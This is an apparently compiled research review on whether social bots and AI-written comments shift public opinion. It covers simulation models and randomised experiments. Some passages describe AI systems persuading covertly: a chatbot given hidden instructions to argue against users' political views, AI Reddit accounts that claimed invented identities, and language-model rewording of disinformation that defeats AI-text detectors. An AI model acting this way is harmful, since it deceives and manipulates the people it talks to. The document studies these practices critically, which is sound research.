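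The size of this estimate is a reason to distrust it. Each competing request lowered the chance of a bot comment by only about 0.04 percentage points, and posts received about 0.1% fewer comments per competing request. The estimate divides the second figure by the first, which turns a tiny difference in comments into a huge effect. If posts made at busy moments got 0.1% fewer comments for any other reason, such as competition for readers, the estimate would look the same even if the bot had no effect. The researchers think that posts made within one minute hardly compete on so large a platform, but a difference of 0.1% is difficult to rule out.

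The main comparison is more believable, and a randomised online experiment with 348 active Weibo users supports it. *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (Gies College of Business, 2025) reports that participants said they were more likely to like or comment on a post if it had a comment from the bot or a person than if it had none, with no significant difference between the bot and the person. Their answers may differ from what they would do.

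Users who received a comment from the bot wrote more posts about the bot, but not more posts in total. Lysyakov told INFORMS that the extra engagement was often with other people who had joined the discussion rather than with the bot's comment.

Wan and colleagues found a link on the same platform between the number of bots and the number of non-neutral comments. If covert bots also attract comments, they cause part of this link, even if they change nobody's opinion. This would not explain the weaker link between the share of bots and the share of non-neutral comments, because extra commenters who are like the earlier ones leave the non-neutral share unchanged.

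## Simulations of how a few bots could tip a debate

Public comments don't show the opinions of people who stay silent. To study these people, researchers can build an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated users follow simple rules. The researchers can see what every simulated user thinks, including those who don't comment, and can run the same kind of debate with and without bots.

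Several of these models start from Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, in which people who feel outnumbered stop speaking. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents support a street closure, but only 100 of them comment, while 200 of the 400 opponents do. Supporters who read the comments see twice as many people against the closure as for it, so some of the 100 stop commenting and the next reader sees a larger gap. The theory describes what people say in public, so the side that goes quiet can still be the majority.

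### The Duisburg-Essen model

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated this process with 1,000 users, split about evenly between two opinions. The network grew by preferential attachment, meaning that new users mostly linked to users who already had many links, so a few ended up with far more contacts than the rest.

*The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) gives its simulated users the same behaviour and sets out the full rule. Each user has a fixed opinion and a fixed willingness to self-censor, w, between 0 and 1. In every round, the user counts the neighbours who openly agree (S) and openly disagree (O), ignoring those who stay silent.

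δ = (S − O) / (S + O)

T = T from the last round + δ, but never below 0

c = 2 / (1 + e^(−T)) − 1

T is a running total of the support a user has encountered, and c is the user's confidence. The user speaks if c is greater than w and otherwise stays silent. The printed formula omits the final −1, which must be a mistake, because without it confidence would never fall below 1 and nobody would ever be silent.

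Mia, a simulated user, supports the street closure. Her w is 0.3 and her T starts at 0.8. Four of her neighbours openly support the closure and three openly oppose it. Two more are bots that post against it in every round. One of the supporters near her falls silent in round 2, and another in round 3.

| Round | For | Against (with 2 bots) | δ | T | Confidence c | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
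| Start | | | | 0.80 | 0.38 | speaks |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.11 | 0.69 | 0.33 | speaks |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 | silent |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | silent |

Mia still supports the closure in round 3, but her neighbours now count one fewer supporter. Without the bots, she would have seen four comments for the closure and three against. If that balance had lasted, her confidence would have risen to 0.55 by round 3.

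T can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. If Mia had first spent ten rounds among neighbours who all agreed with her, her T would be 10.8, and it would take 11 rounds of unanimous opposition to silence her. So under this rule, bots have the most influence early in a debate.

### How often the bots' side won

Ross and colleagues write that, in a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2% to 4% of the network can be enough to "tip over the opinion climate in two out of three cases", depending on the density of the network and the bots' position in it. According to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), the side with bots won 66% of the time in the simulations. Without bots, each side won half the time, so the bots would change the winner in about 16 debates out of 100.

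The most central user's opinion became the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time, so one very well-connected user had roughly as much influence as 20 to 40 bots. This fits the Twitter studies in which prominent accounts mattered more than bots.

So few bots can matter because most simulated users are silent at first. With the starting values that Cabrera and colleagues used, average confidence is 0.24, so only about 240 of 1,000 users speak, or 120 on each side. Bots always speak, so 20 to 40 of them supply about 8% to 15% of the early comments. Chance usually gives one side about a dozen more speakers than the other, and 20 extra speakers on the smaller side are often enough to reverse that lead.

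The even split matters a great deal. If 60% of users held one opinion, about 144 of them would speak at first, against 96 on the other side, and adding 40 bots to the smaller side would still leave it behind. Cabrera and colleagues, who simulated no bots, found that their results were more sensitive to the split than to any other starting value they tested. When fewer than about 30% of users held a given opinion, almost none of them kept expressing it.

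Cabrera and colleagues also divided the network into communities with few links between them. This made one opinion less likely to fall silent everywhere, because a minority could keep talking in some communities. Ross and colleagues' network had no such divisions, so their model may overstate how far a spiral of silence spreads on a platform where people talk mostly within groups.

In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an opinion piece for the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, Gallwitz and Kreil called the simulation "methodologically bizarre" and complained that the researchers could not name any account they considered a social bot. This is a good objection to The Star's report that the study had shown bots to be "well capable of shaping public opinion". It is a weaker objection to the paper, whose abstract claims only to show a mechanism by which bots "could" shape social norms. A simulation can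 show that without any real bots, though it can't show that the mechanism operates on any platform.

### Bots on both sides

In the Duisburg-Essen model, all the bots support one side. In *Agents of Discord*, Lu and Lee (2024) simulated political bots at both ends of the opinion scale, as when rival campaigns each run their own. In their bounded-confidence model, people change their opinions but ignore views too far from their own.

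*Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes a standard version of this rule. In that version, opinions are numbers, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and each person has a tolerance, ε. Each round, a person's new opinion is the average of their own opinion and all the neighbouring opinions that differ from it by no more than ε.

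In an invented example that uses this rule, two neighbours have opinions of 0.36 and 0.64 about the street closure. Both also see two bots that always post 0.1 and two that always post 0.9.

| Tolerance | Final opinions without bots | Final opinions with bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

With a tolerance of 0.3 and no bots, the neighbours both move to 0.50 after one round. With bots, the first neighbour averages its own 0.36, the other's 0.64 and two bots at 0.1, and moves to 0.30. The second moves to 0.70. They are now 0.40 apart, which exceeds the tolerance, so they ignore each other and drift towards the bots on their own side. At a tolerance of 0.2 they ignore the bots from the start, and at 1.0 the two pairs of bots cancel each other out.

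Lu and Lee found the same pattern on larger networks. Deploying bots equally on both sides increased polarisation, but only within certain ranges of tolerance, and both low and high tolerance slowed it. In a master's thesis, Lu (2024) also found that polarisation rose steadily with homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people. Polarisation was weaker when the bots took moderate positions, when people trusted them less or when they were at the edge of the network.

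*Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which bots never change their opinion. If one side has more bots in this model, they can shift everyone else's opinions towards their own. In the invented example, if only the two bots at 0.1 are present and the tolerance is 0.3, both neighbours end up at 0.1. An observer would see agreement and might conclude that the bots had calmed the debate.

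These results also depend on how stubborn people are. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, another standard rule, people keep giving some weight to their starting opinion. If the two neighbours gave half the weight to their starting opinions, bots on both sides would push them to about 0.26 and 0.74 instead of 0.10 and 0.90.

### Visible and private opinion

Ross and colleagues' model assumes that users never change their minds, so the visible majority can flip while all 1,000 private opinions stay the same. In reality, a long silence might eventually affect what people believe, because, as *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) points out, somebody has to voice an alternative before it can change anyone's opinion. Bounded-confidence models let opinions change but assume that users always show what they think.

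Sohn (2025), in *When Opinions Polarize Without Persuasion*, modelled 1,000 users whose attitudes ranged from −1 to 1. Users moved towards a neighbour's stated opinion if it was within their tolerance and away from it if it was not. They also became more reluctant to speak when they seemed to be outnumbered. Stated opinions were consistently more polarised than attitudes. The gap was largest at a tolerance of about 1.4, where the polarisation index levelled off at about 0.2 for stated opinions and 0.1 for attitudes. Many users were silent at that point, including some with extreme views who thought they were in the minority.

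In some of Sohn's simulations, 10 of the 1,000 users were "elites" who always spoke, never changed their minds and had 1.5 times the usual reach. Sohn did not simulate bots, but ten bots with an unusually large audience would behave the same way. When the elites held extreme views, attitudes could become much more polarised, whether the elites agreed with each other or split evenly. When they held moderate views, attitudes stayed close together. So in the model, a few outspoken accounts can change private attitudes, but their reach is greater than that of most bots in the 2016 debate data.

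### Three assumptions about readers

The Duisburg-Essen result depends on people noticing the balance of comments. Simulated users accurately count every open supporter and opponent among their neighbours. Real readers see only a few comments, in an order the platform chooses. Cabrera and colleagues cite a study by Neubaum and Krämer in which what people saw online only slightly affected their sense of overall opinion. If the real effect is small, each round would move a person's confidence less than the model assumes, and a spiral could take longer to develop than the debate lasts.

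In the model, a bot's comment also counts the same as any other. If Mia recognised one of her two bots and ignored it, she would count four comments for the closure and four against in round 1. Her confidence would stay at 0.38 and she would keep speaking. The Star reports that the more human a bot's behaviour was, the more influence it had in the simulation.

How well people recognise bots depends partly on their politics. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, asked 656 people to tell Twitter bots with partisan personas from humans. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. A model could include these mistakes by letting users ignore some hostile comments from both bots and people. These users would be harder to silence but would underestimate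 how many real people disagree with them.

Finally, the simulated users see their neighbouring bots in every round, as often as they see people. Real users probably see such accounts much less often, judging by the Twitter feeds that Eady and colleagues collected. Links in Cabrera and colleagues' network also run both ways, whereas on X a bot can follow thousands of people without any of them following it back.

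In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian simulated a single bot, 1% of the network, on a platform with a simple recommendation system. They suggest that bots can affect people's views through what the system recommends, even if those people never interact with a bot. Follower counts alone would not measure this indirect influence.

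### Measurements that would fix the parameters

Researchers could replace most of the assumed values in these models with measured ones.

| Parameter | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Split of private opinion | An anonymous poll on the issue |
| Willingness to self-censor | A questionnaire on this trait, given to users of the platform |
| Effect of others' comments on confidence | Experiments that vary the balance of comments and record who then speaks |
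| Number and position of bots | Hand-checked account labels combined with data on who follows whom |
| How often people see bots | Logs of what appeared on volunteers' screens |
| Weight people give to suspected bots | Recognition tests with real threads, followed by questions about majority opinion |
| Tolerance | Attitudes before and after people read views at a known distance from their own |
| Homophily | Survey answers from people who follow or reply to each other |
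| Length of a round | The number of comments people read between two of their own |

Cabrera and colleagues checked their model by watching small runs, testing extreme cases, reproducing some earlier results and varying the starting values. These checks can find programming errors and fragile results, but none compares the simulation with a real debate. A direct test would use the measured values to predict which side would fall silent in a particular discussion, then check the prediction against the comments and a private poll.

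*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) applies an opinion model to real Twitter data. The researchers estimated users' opinions, identified bots and calculated the average opinion with and without them. In the Brexit data, most bots opposed Brexit, yet they had almost no effect on the average. This estimate accounts for how active and well connected the bots were, unlike the 2% to 4% share alone. But it still comes from a model, since nobody observed the same users without the bots.

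## Randomised experiments with comments and automated accounts

Simulated users react to comments however the programmer decides. To learn how real people react, researchers randomly choose who sees comments and who doesn't. If the city with the street closure shows angry comments to a random half of the visitors to its page, keen drivers and people in a bad mood will be about equally common in both halves. Any later difference too big to be chance must therefore come from the comments.

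Most of these experiments test either comments or bots, but not comments posted by bots, so it takes several of them to cover each step from a bot's comment to a reader's opinion.

### Two comments under a Facebook post

Donati and Song worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to run the largest experiment on comments. In early 2025 they advertised posts on subjects such as voting rights and policing to about 135,000 Facebook users, who wrote about 1,500 comments.

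The comments were a poor guide to how the audience responded. In strongly Republican areas, about three quarters of the comments took a conservative stance, so someone who read only the comments would have thought that most people who responded disliked the posts. But there were only 1.3 comments for every 100 people reached in those areas, compared with about 7 likes and other friendly reactions.

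In March and April 2025, Donati and Song advertised a post about environmental justice to about a million new users. Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned each user to a version with no visible comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. The picture, text and number of shares were the same in every version, and the number of reactions was similar. A program hid new comments as soon as people posted them, so the visible comments on each version stayed the same.

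Facebook shows the comments on an advertisement only to people who click to open them. Before clicking, users could see how many comments there were, but not what the comments said.

| Action | Rate with no comments | Change with supportive comments | Change with opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding the post | 0.254% | +0.049 points | +0.048 points |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 0.020% | −0.003 points | +0.009 points |
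| Clicking the link to the organisation | 0.228% | +0.003 points | +0.034 points |

Supportive and opposing comments made people equally likely to expand the post, as expected if nobody knew the stance beforehand. After that, only opposing comments made a clear difference, raising reactions, comments and shares by 43% and link clicks by 15%.

The 43% increase is from a very low base. At the rate of the group without comments, the roughly 265,000 people in the group with opposing comments would have reacted, commented or shared about 53 times, and the opposing comments added about 24 more. Fewer than six people in a thousand engaged with the post in any way, so over 99% never opened the comments.

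The result also depends on only six comments, because each person in the group with only opposing comments saw one of three posts with two comments each. Donati and Song repeated the analysis leaving out each post in turn, and the results were stable. The effects of opposing and supportive comments were still distinguishable under a stricter statistical test, though some other estimates became less certain.

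About nine tenths of the extra interactions supported the post. Donati and Song suggest that visible criticism may prompt people who agree with a post to defend it. The effect was largest in Republican areas and too small to measure reliably in Democratic ones.

### More engagement, fewer donations

Clicks and likes don't show what people believe, so Donati and Song ran a second experiment with 3,868 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw three of the organisation's posts. Depending on the group, each post had no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments. Comments of either kind made people spend about 25 seconds longer on the posts, an increase of around 40%.

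The researchers then asked participants about the organisation and about racial issues. They also entered everyone in a $100 lottery and asked how much of any winnings they would give to Color of Change. A pledge could cost participants money, because the researchers would deduct it from a winner's prize.

Opposing comments made attitudes less progressive by 0.12 standard deviations. They mostly changed how people rated the organisation and how important they found issues such as education. They also lowered the share of people who promised a donation by 5.3 percentage points, from 73% without comments. Supportive comments had no clear effect on attitudes or promised donations.

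Opposing comments increased engagement on Facebook and reduced support in the survey. These results are compatible because different people can produce them. Suppose three people attack the street closure and thirty supporters answer them, while two hundred others read the attacks, write nothing and like the closure slightly less than before. The thread would appear to favour the closure, although the average reader had become less supportive. Donati and Song didn't observe this in a single audience, since their two experiments used different people, but a researcher who studies only comment threads could not rule it out.

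The organisation might even gain money from its critics. With 15% more visitors to its website and a 7% lower share of visitors donating, it would receive about 7% more donations. This assumes that the extra visitors are as generous as the others, which Donati and Song doubt because many of the extra visitors came from less progressive areas.

The survey also tested whether comments change people's sense of majority opinion. Participants estimated how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality, and earned more for accurate guesses. After reading opposing comments, Democrats thought progressive views were less common. The shift was smaller and not statistically significant among Republicans, and independents showed no shift. Donations fell among both Republicans and Democrats, so a changed sense of majority opinion can't fully explain the drop. Some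 readers may have believed the criticism.

Real Facebook users wrote every comment in both experiments, so the results show how comments affect readers, but not how often bots write such comments or whether readers would trust them. If nobody can tell that a bot wrote a comment, it should have the same effect as the same words from a person. But a slogan that a bot pastes 150 times under a post is easier to recognise as a bot's work than any of the comments Donati and Song used.

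Every post in the experiments was progressive and every opposing comment was conservative, so the researchers can't tell whether readers reacted to disagreement itself or to conservative views in particular.

### Comments that researchers invented

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, for example by inventing comments from ordinary citizens. Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested its effect by putting forged comments under online news items about three subjects: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the use of poison gas in Syria and interference in the 2016 American election. According to the University of Passau's *New article published*, a few forged comments were enough to distort readers' impression of public opinion in the intended direction.

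Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and found that the comments could also change readers' opinions and make them less certain. The uncertainty alone might be enough for an operator who only wants to sow doubt.

The researchers also tried to protect some people beforehand with "inoculation", a warning meant to prepare them for manipulation. Only one of the three kinds worked. It refuted the same arguments that the forged comments later used, and its protection didn't last. This is discouraging for media literacy campaigns, because they can't refute every argument in advance and keep repeating the refutations.

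The experiments show that forged comments can change the answers of people who have just read them. They do not show how many people read such comments in ordinary life, or whether any real campaign changed opinion. EU vs Disinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, summed up the research with the words "Disinformation works", which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

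Deleting forged comments later may not undo their effect. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which false information continued to shape people's attitudes even after they recognised that it was false. The researcher Emily Thorson calls these lingering effects belief echoes.

In an earlier experiment, the comments changed people's idea of what others thought much more than their own opinions. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Science by social media*, showed 393 Americans a blog post that either accepted or rejected the science of climate change. Ten comments by invented readers followed, either all accepting or all rejecting the science.

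Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers agreed with the post. The average guess was about 64 when the comments agreed with the post and 48 when they disagreed. The effect was almost the same for both posts.

Their own views on climate change barely moved. Among people who read the scientific post, average acceptance of climate science was 3.41 on a five-point scale after supportive comments and 3.40 after hostile ones. Lewandowsky and colleagues nevertheless argue that the comments had an indirect effect. Their argument multiplies two links:

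indirect effect = (effect of comments on perceived agreement) × (link between perceived agreement and attitude)

The experiment establishes the first link because it randomly assigned the comments people saw. But perceived agreement was not randomly assigned, so the second link is only a correlation. People who accept climate science may assume that other readers do too, which would produce the correlation even if perceived agreement had no effect on anyone's views.

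Lewandowsky and colleagues calculate from this model that hostile comments under the scientific post would lower acceptance by 0.13 points, which could matter on a blog with 1.5 million readers. The measured difference between the two groups was 0.01. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.13, but it doesn't provide evidence for one.

The researchers did find a direct effect among the 183 people who spent between 100 seconds and half an hour on the comments. However, this group was no longer random, because the comments may have influenced who kept reading. Someone who accepts climate science might stop reading ten hostile comments after a few seconds.

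### Does it help to reword the slogans?

Many operators post the same text repeatedly, which makes their accounts easier to find. A language model can reword a message as many times as an operator wants. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether such rewording also makes the message more convincing.

One experiment used posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and one claiming that an elite was exploiting the pandemic for profit. ChatGPT reworded the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied but kept most of the meaning. The 1,200 participants saw identical copies, reworded copies or unrelated posts.

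Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample. Reworded copies increased perceived agreement with the campaign's broader story by 1.7 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.2). The estimate for identical copies was 1.2 points (−0.3 to 2.7).

The data can't show whether rewording or copying is more effective. Only the estimate for rewording is statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0. Identical copies did make people less willing to share the posts, which may be a reason for operators to avoid them.

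In a separate analysis, reworded copies increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans already believed the claims much more, so the copies may have reinforced existing views. Dash and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and its p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The clearest advantage for an operator is concealment. The researchers found that programs for detecting AI-written text performed poorly on the reworded posts.

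### Following, thanking and arguing with bots

Other researchers have randomised contact with the automated account itself. In the 2018 paper *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared messages from the other side of politics. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

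Donati and Song cite this work for the idea that opposing views can backfire by provoking resistance, but readers in their own survey moved towards the opposing comments. Many things could explain the difference, including the length of exposure, the subject and who wrote the messages. The bot in the Twitter experiment only passed on what people had written, so its results are mainly about opposing views rather than automation.

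A bot can also try to influence what people do without arguing for anything. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small awards would encourage Reddit users to write more. The researchers gave awards to posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and gave none to a control group. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from an account that introduced itself as a bot. Each award came with a message that either praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the user had won a lottery. The experiment included 2,442 posts and comments.

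None of the awards made people write more over the next 12 hours. People were more likely to send a thank-you message to the human-looking account than to the bot. Recipients of lottery awards from the bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group, so those awards seemed to do harm.

The harm may be a chance result of running many tests. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, but reported uncorrected p-values after their results differed from what they expected. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, the method would require the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The smallest they report for a fall in activity is 0.009, which would not meet that limit. The evidence that the awards did not raise activity is more convincing, although Oda and colleagues warn that their groups may have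 been too small to detect a weak effect.

An award gives the recipient nothing to agree or disagree with, so it is a poor substitute for a comment. On Weibo, an official chatbot comments on posts, and the posts it commented on drew more replies.

*Automated influencers* (2026) reports two experiments in which bots took part in discussions about the environment. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The bots followed different strategies, such as taking extreme positions, imitating the other person or gradually increasing their agreement.

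In groups of five (718 participants), people spotted the extreme bot most easily. Knowing that a bot was present made people resist it and often strengthened their existing views. In pairs (633 participants), bots changed attitudes more effectively, especially with subtle strategies. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so these effects can't be compared with those of the other experiments.

These results suggest that an operator benefits from a quiet bot that talks to one person at a time, while most bots in comment streams are loud and address everyone. The comparison between groups and pairs is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment, because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other.

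### The covert comments on Reddit

The most realistic test of covert AI comments did not lead to a published paper. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-controlled accounts reply to people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. They did this without telling users or moderators, and some accounts claimed invented identities and experiences.

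The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and it caused an outcry. According to a draft summary, the AI comments were several times as persuasive as people's comments, but the researchers decided not to publish the results. Without a full paper, other researchers can't check the comparison. Even if the claim is right, the result comes from a forum whose users ask for counterarguments, and the experiment counted a comment as persuasive when a user publicly acknowledged a change of mind.

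The affair made later experiments harder. Oda and colleagues write that Reddit acted more aggressively against automated accounts because language models had spread and were being abused. Six months into their own experiment, Reddit "shadow banned" two of their supposedly human accounts, hiding the accounts' activity without telling them. The researchers hadn't asked their participants for consent either, and they decided not to collect more data because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

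### Eight weeks of hints or one open argument

Researchers can test covert persuasion more safely on a platform they control. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited American voters to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

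For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was meant to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

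Velez and colleagues then calculated how many people would vote differently on a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot moved this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more precise three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

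One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by this share estimates the effect on those who received the arguments because of it:

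0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067

This is the same calculation as in the invented example of the broken bot server, except that random assignment replaces the breakdown. The result is about twice the original effect but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

More exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would get a chance to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

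The covert arguments were probably too short to persuade people. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open ones. Both models were capable of persuasion, since they moved opinions strongly when they discussed basic income openly in a separate experiment.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In an earlier test, the chatbot praised social media to users whom the researchers had paid to discuss it, and the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the covert one.

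The persuasion was not completely hidden from people in the covert group, who were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People in the open conversation recognised the persuasion far more clearly, but it still changed their views. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to make persuasion both effective and invisible just by changing a chatbot's instructions. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

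Other experiments also show that chatbots can persuade people by arguing openly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found in an experiment with 83 people that preparing for a discussion by talking to a chatbot that always disagreed changed opinions more than preparing with one that agreed or stayed balanced.

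### Which experiments resemble a bot in a comment stream

| Experiment | Setting | Dose | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donati and Song, field | Facebook | Two real comments under a post | Users unaware of the experiment | Opposing comments raised interactions by 43% and link clicks by 15% |
| Donati and Song, survey | Online survey | Two real comments under each of three posts | People knew they were in a study | Opposing comments cut the share of donors by 7.2% |
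| Zerback and colleagues | Survey with news items | Forged comments | Comments imitated ordinary citizens | Opinions shifted and certainty fell |
| Lewandowsky and colleagues | Survey with a blog post | Ten unanimous invented comments | Comments imitated ordinary readers | Perceived agreement moved by about 16 points, climate attitudes hardly at all |
| Dash and colleagues | Survey with social media posts | Several copies of a message, identical or reworded | Posts imitated ordinary users | Reworded copies slightly raised perceived agreement; no overall change in belief |
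| Bail and colleagues (2018) | Twitter | A month of following a bot | People agreed to follow the account for pay | Republicans became more conservative; no clear change among Democrats |
| Oda and colleagues | Reddit | One award with a short message | Some awards came from a declared bot | No rise in activity |
| *Automated influencers* | Online discussions | One discussion, in a group or a pair | Some people knew or guessed that a bot was present | More attitude change in pairs |
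| Velez and colleagues, covert | Chatbot in everyday use | Eight weeks, with few relevant conversations | Hidden instructions | 1 point |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Chatbot in a survey | One conversation | Obvious attempt to persuade | 21 points |

Eurovision News Spotlight describes networks that mostly posted short, unsolicited comments under the names of supposedly ordinary users. The experiments with forged comments most closely resemble this activity. They provide good evidence that such comments can change readers' impression of what other people believe, and weaker evidence that they change readers' own opinions.

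Even the first effect is probably smaller on a real platform. The survey experiments showed comments to people who had agreed to take part, whereas almost nobody in the Facebook experiment opened the comments. Real threads are also rarely unanimous. On the other hand, some platforms make comments easier to see than Facebook does under its advertisements, and a reader may see the same slogan repeatedly for months.

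The covert chatbot resembles a comment bot because it hides its purpose and writes short messages. But it had private conversations with people who had chosen to use it and come to trust it, which a stranger in a comment section can't count on. Its maker could also lose customers who notice the manipulation, while the operator of 200 fake accounts has no customers and can replace the accounts that a platform deletes.

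A bot that keeps answering one commenter with new arguments is closer to the experiments with pairs and to the open conversation. Language models have made such bots cheap to run. They are still unlikely to produce a shift of 21 points, because a commenter can stop reading at any time, while the people in that experiment were completing a survey.

A more direct experiment would place bot comments under real news posts at random, then later ask people who had seen the posts with or without those comments what they believed. Platforms already have the testing tools for this, but they would have to deceive their users about politics, and the reaction to the Zurich experiment shows how users might respond.
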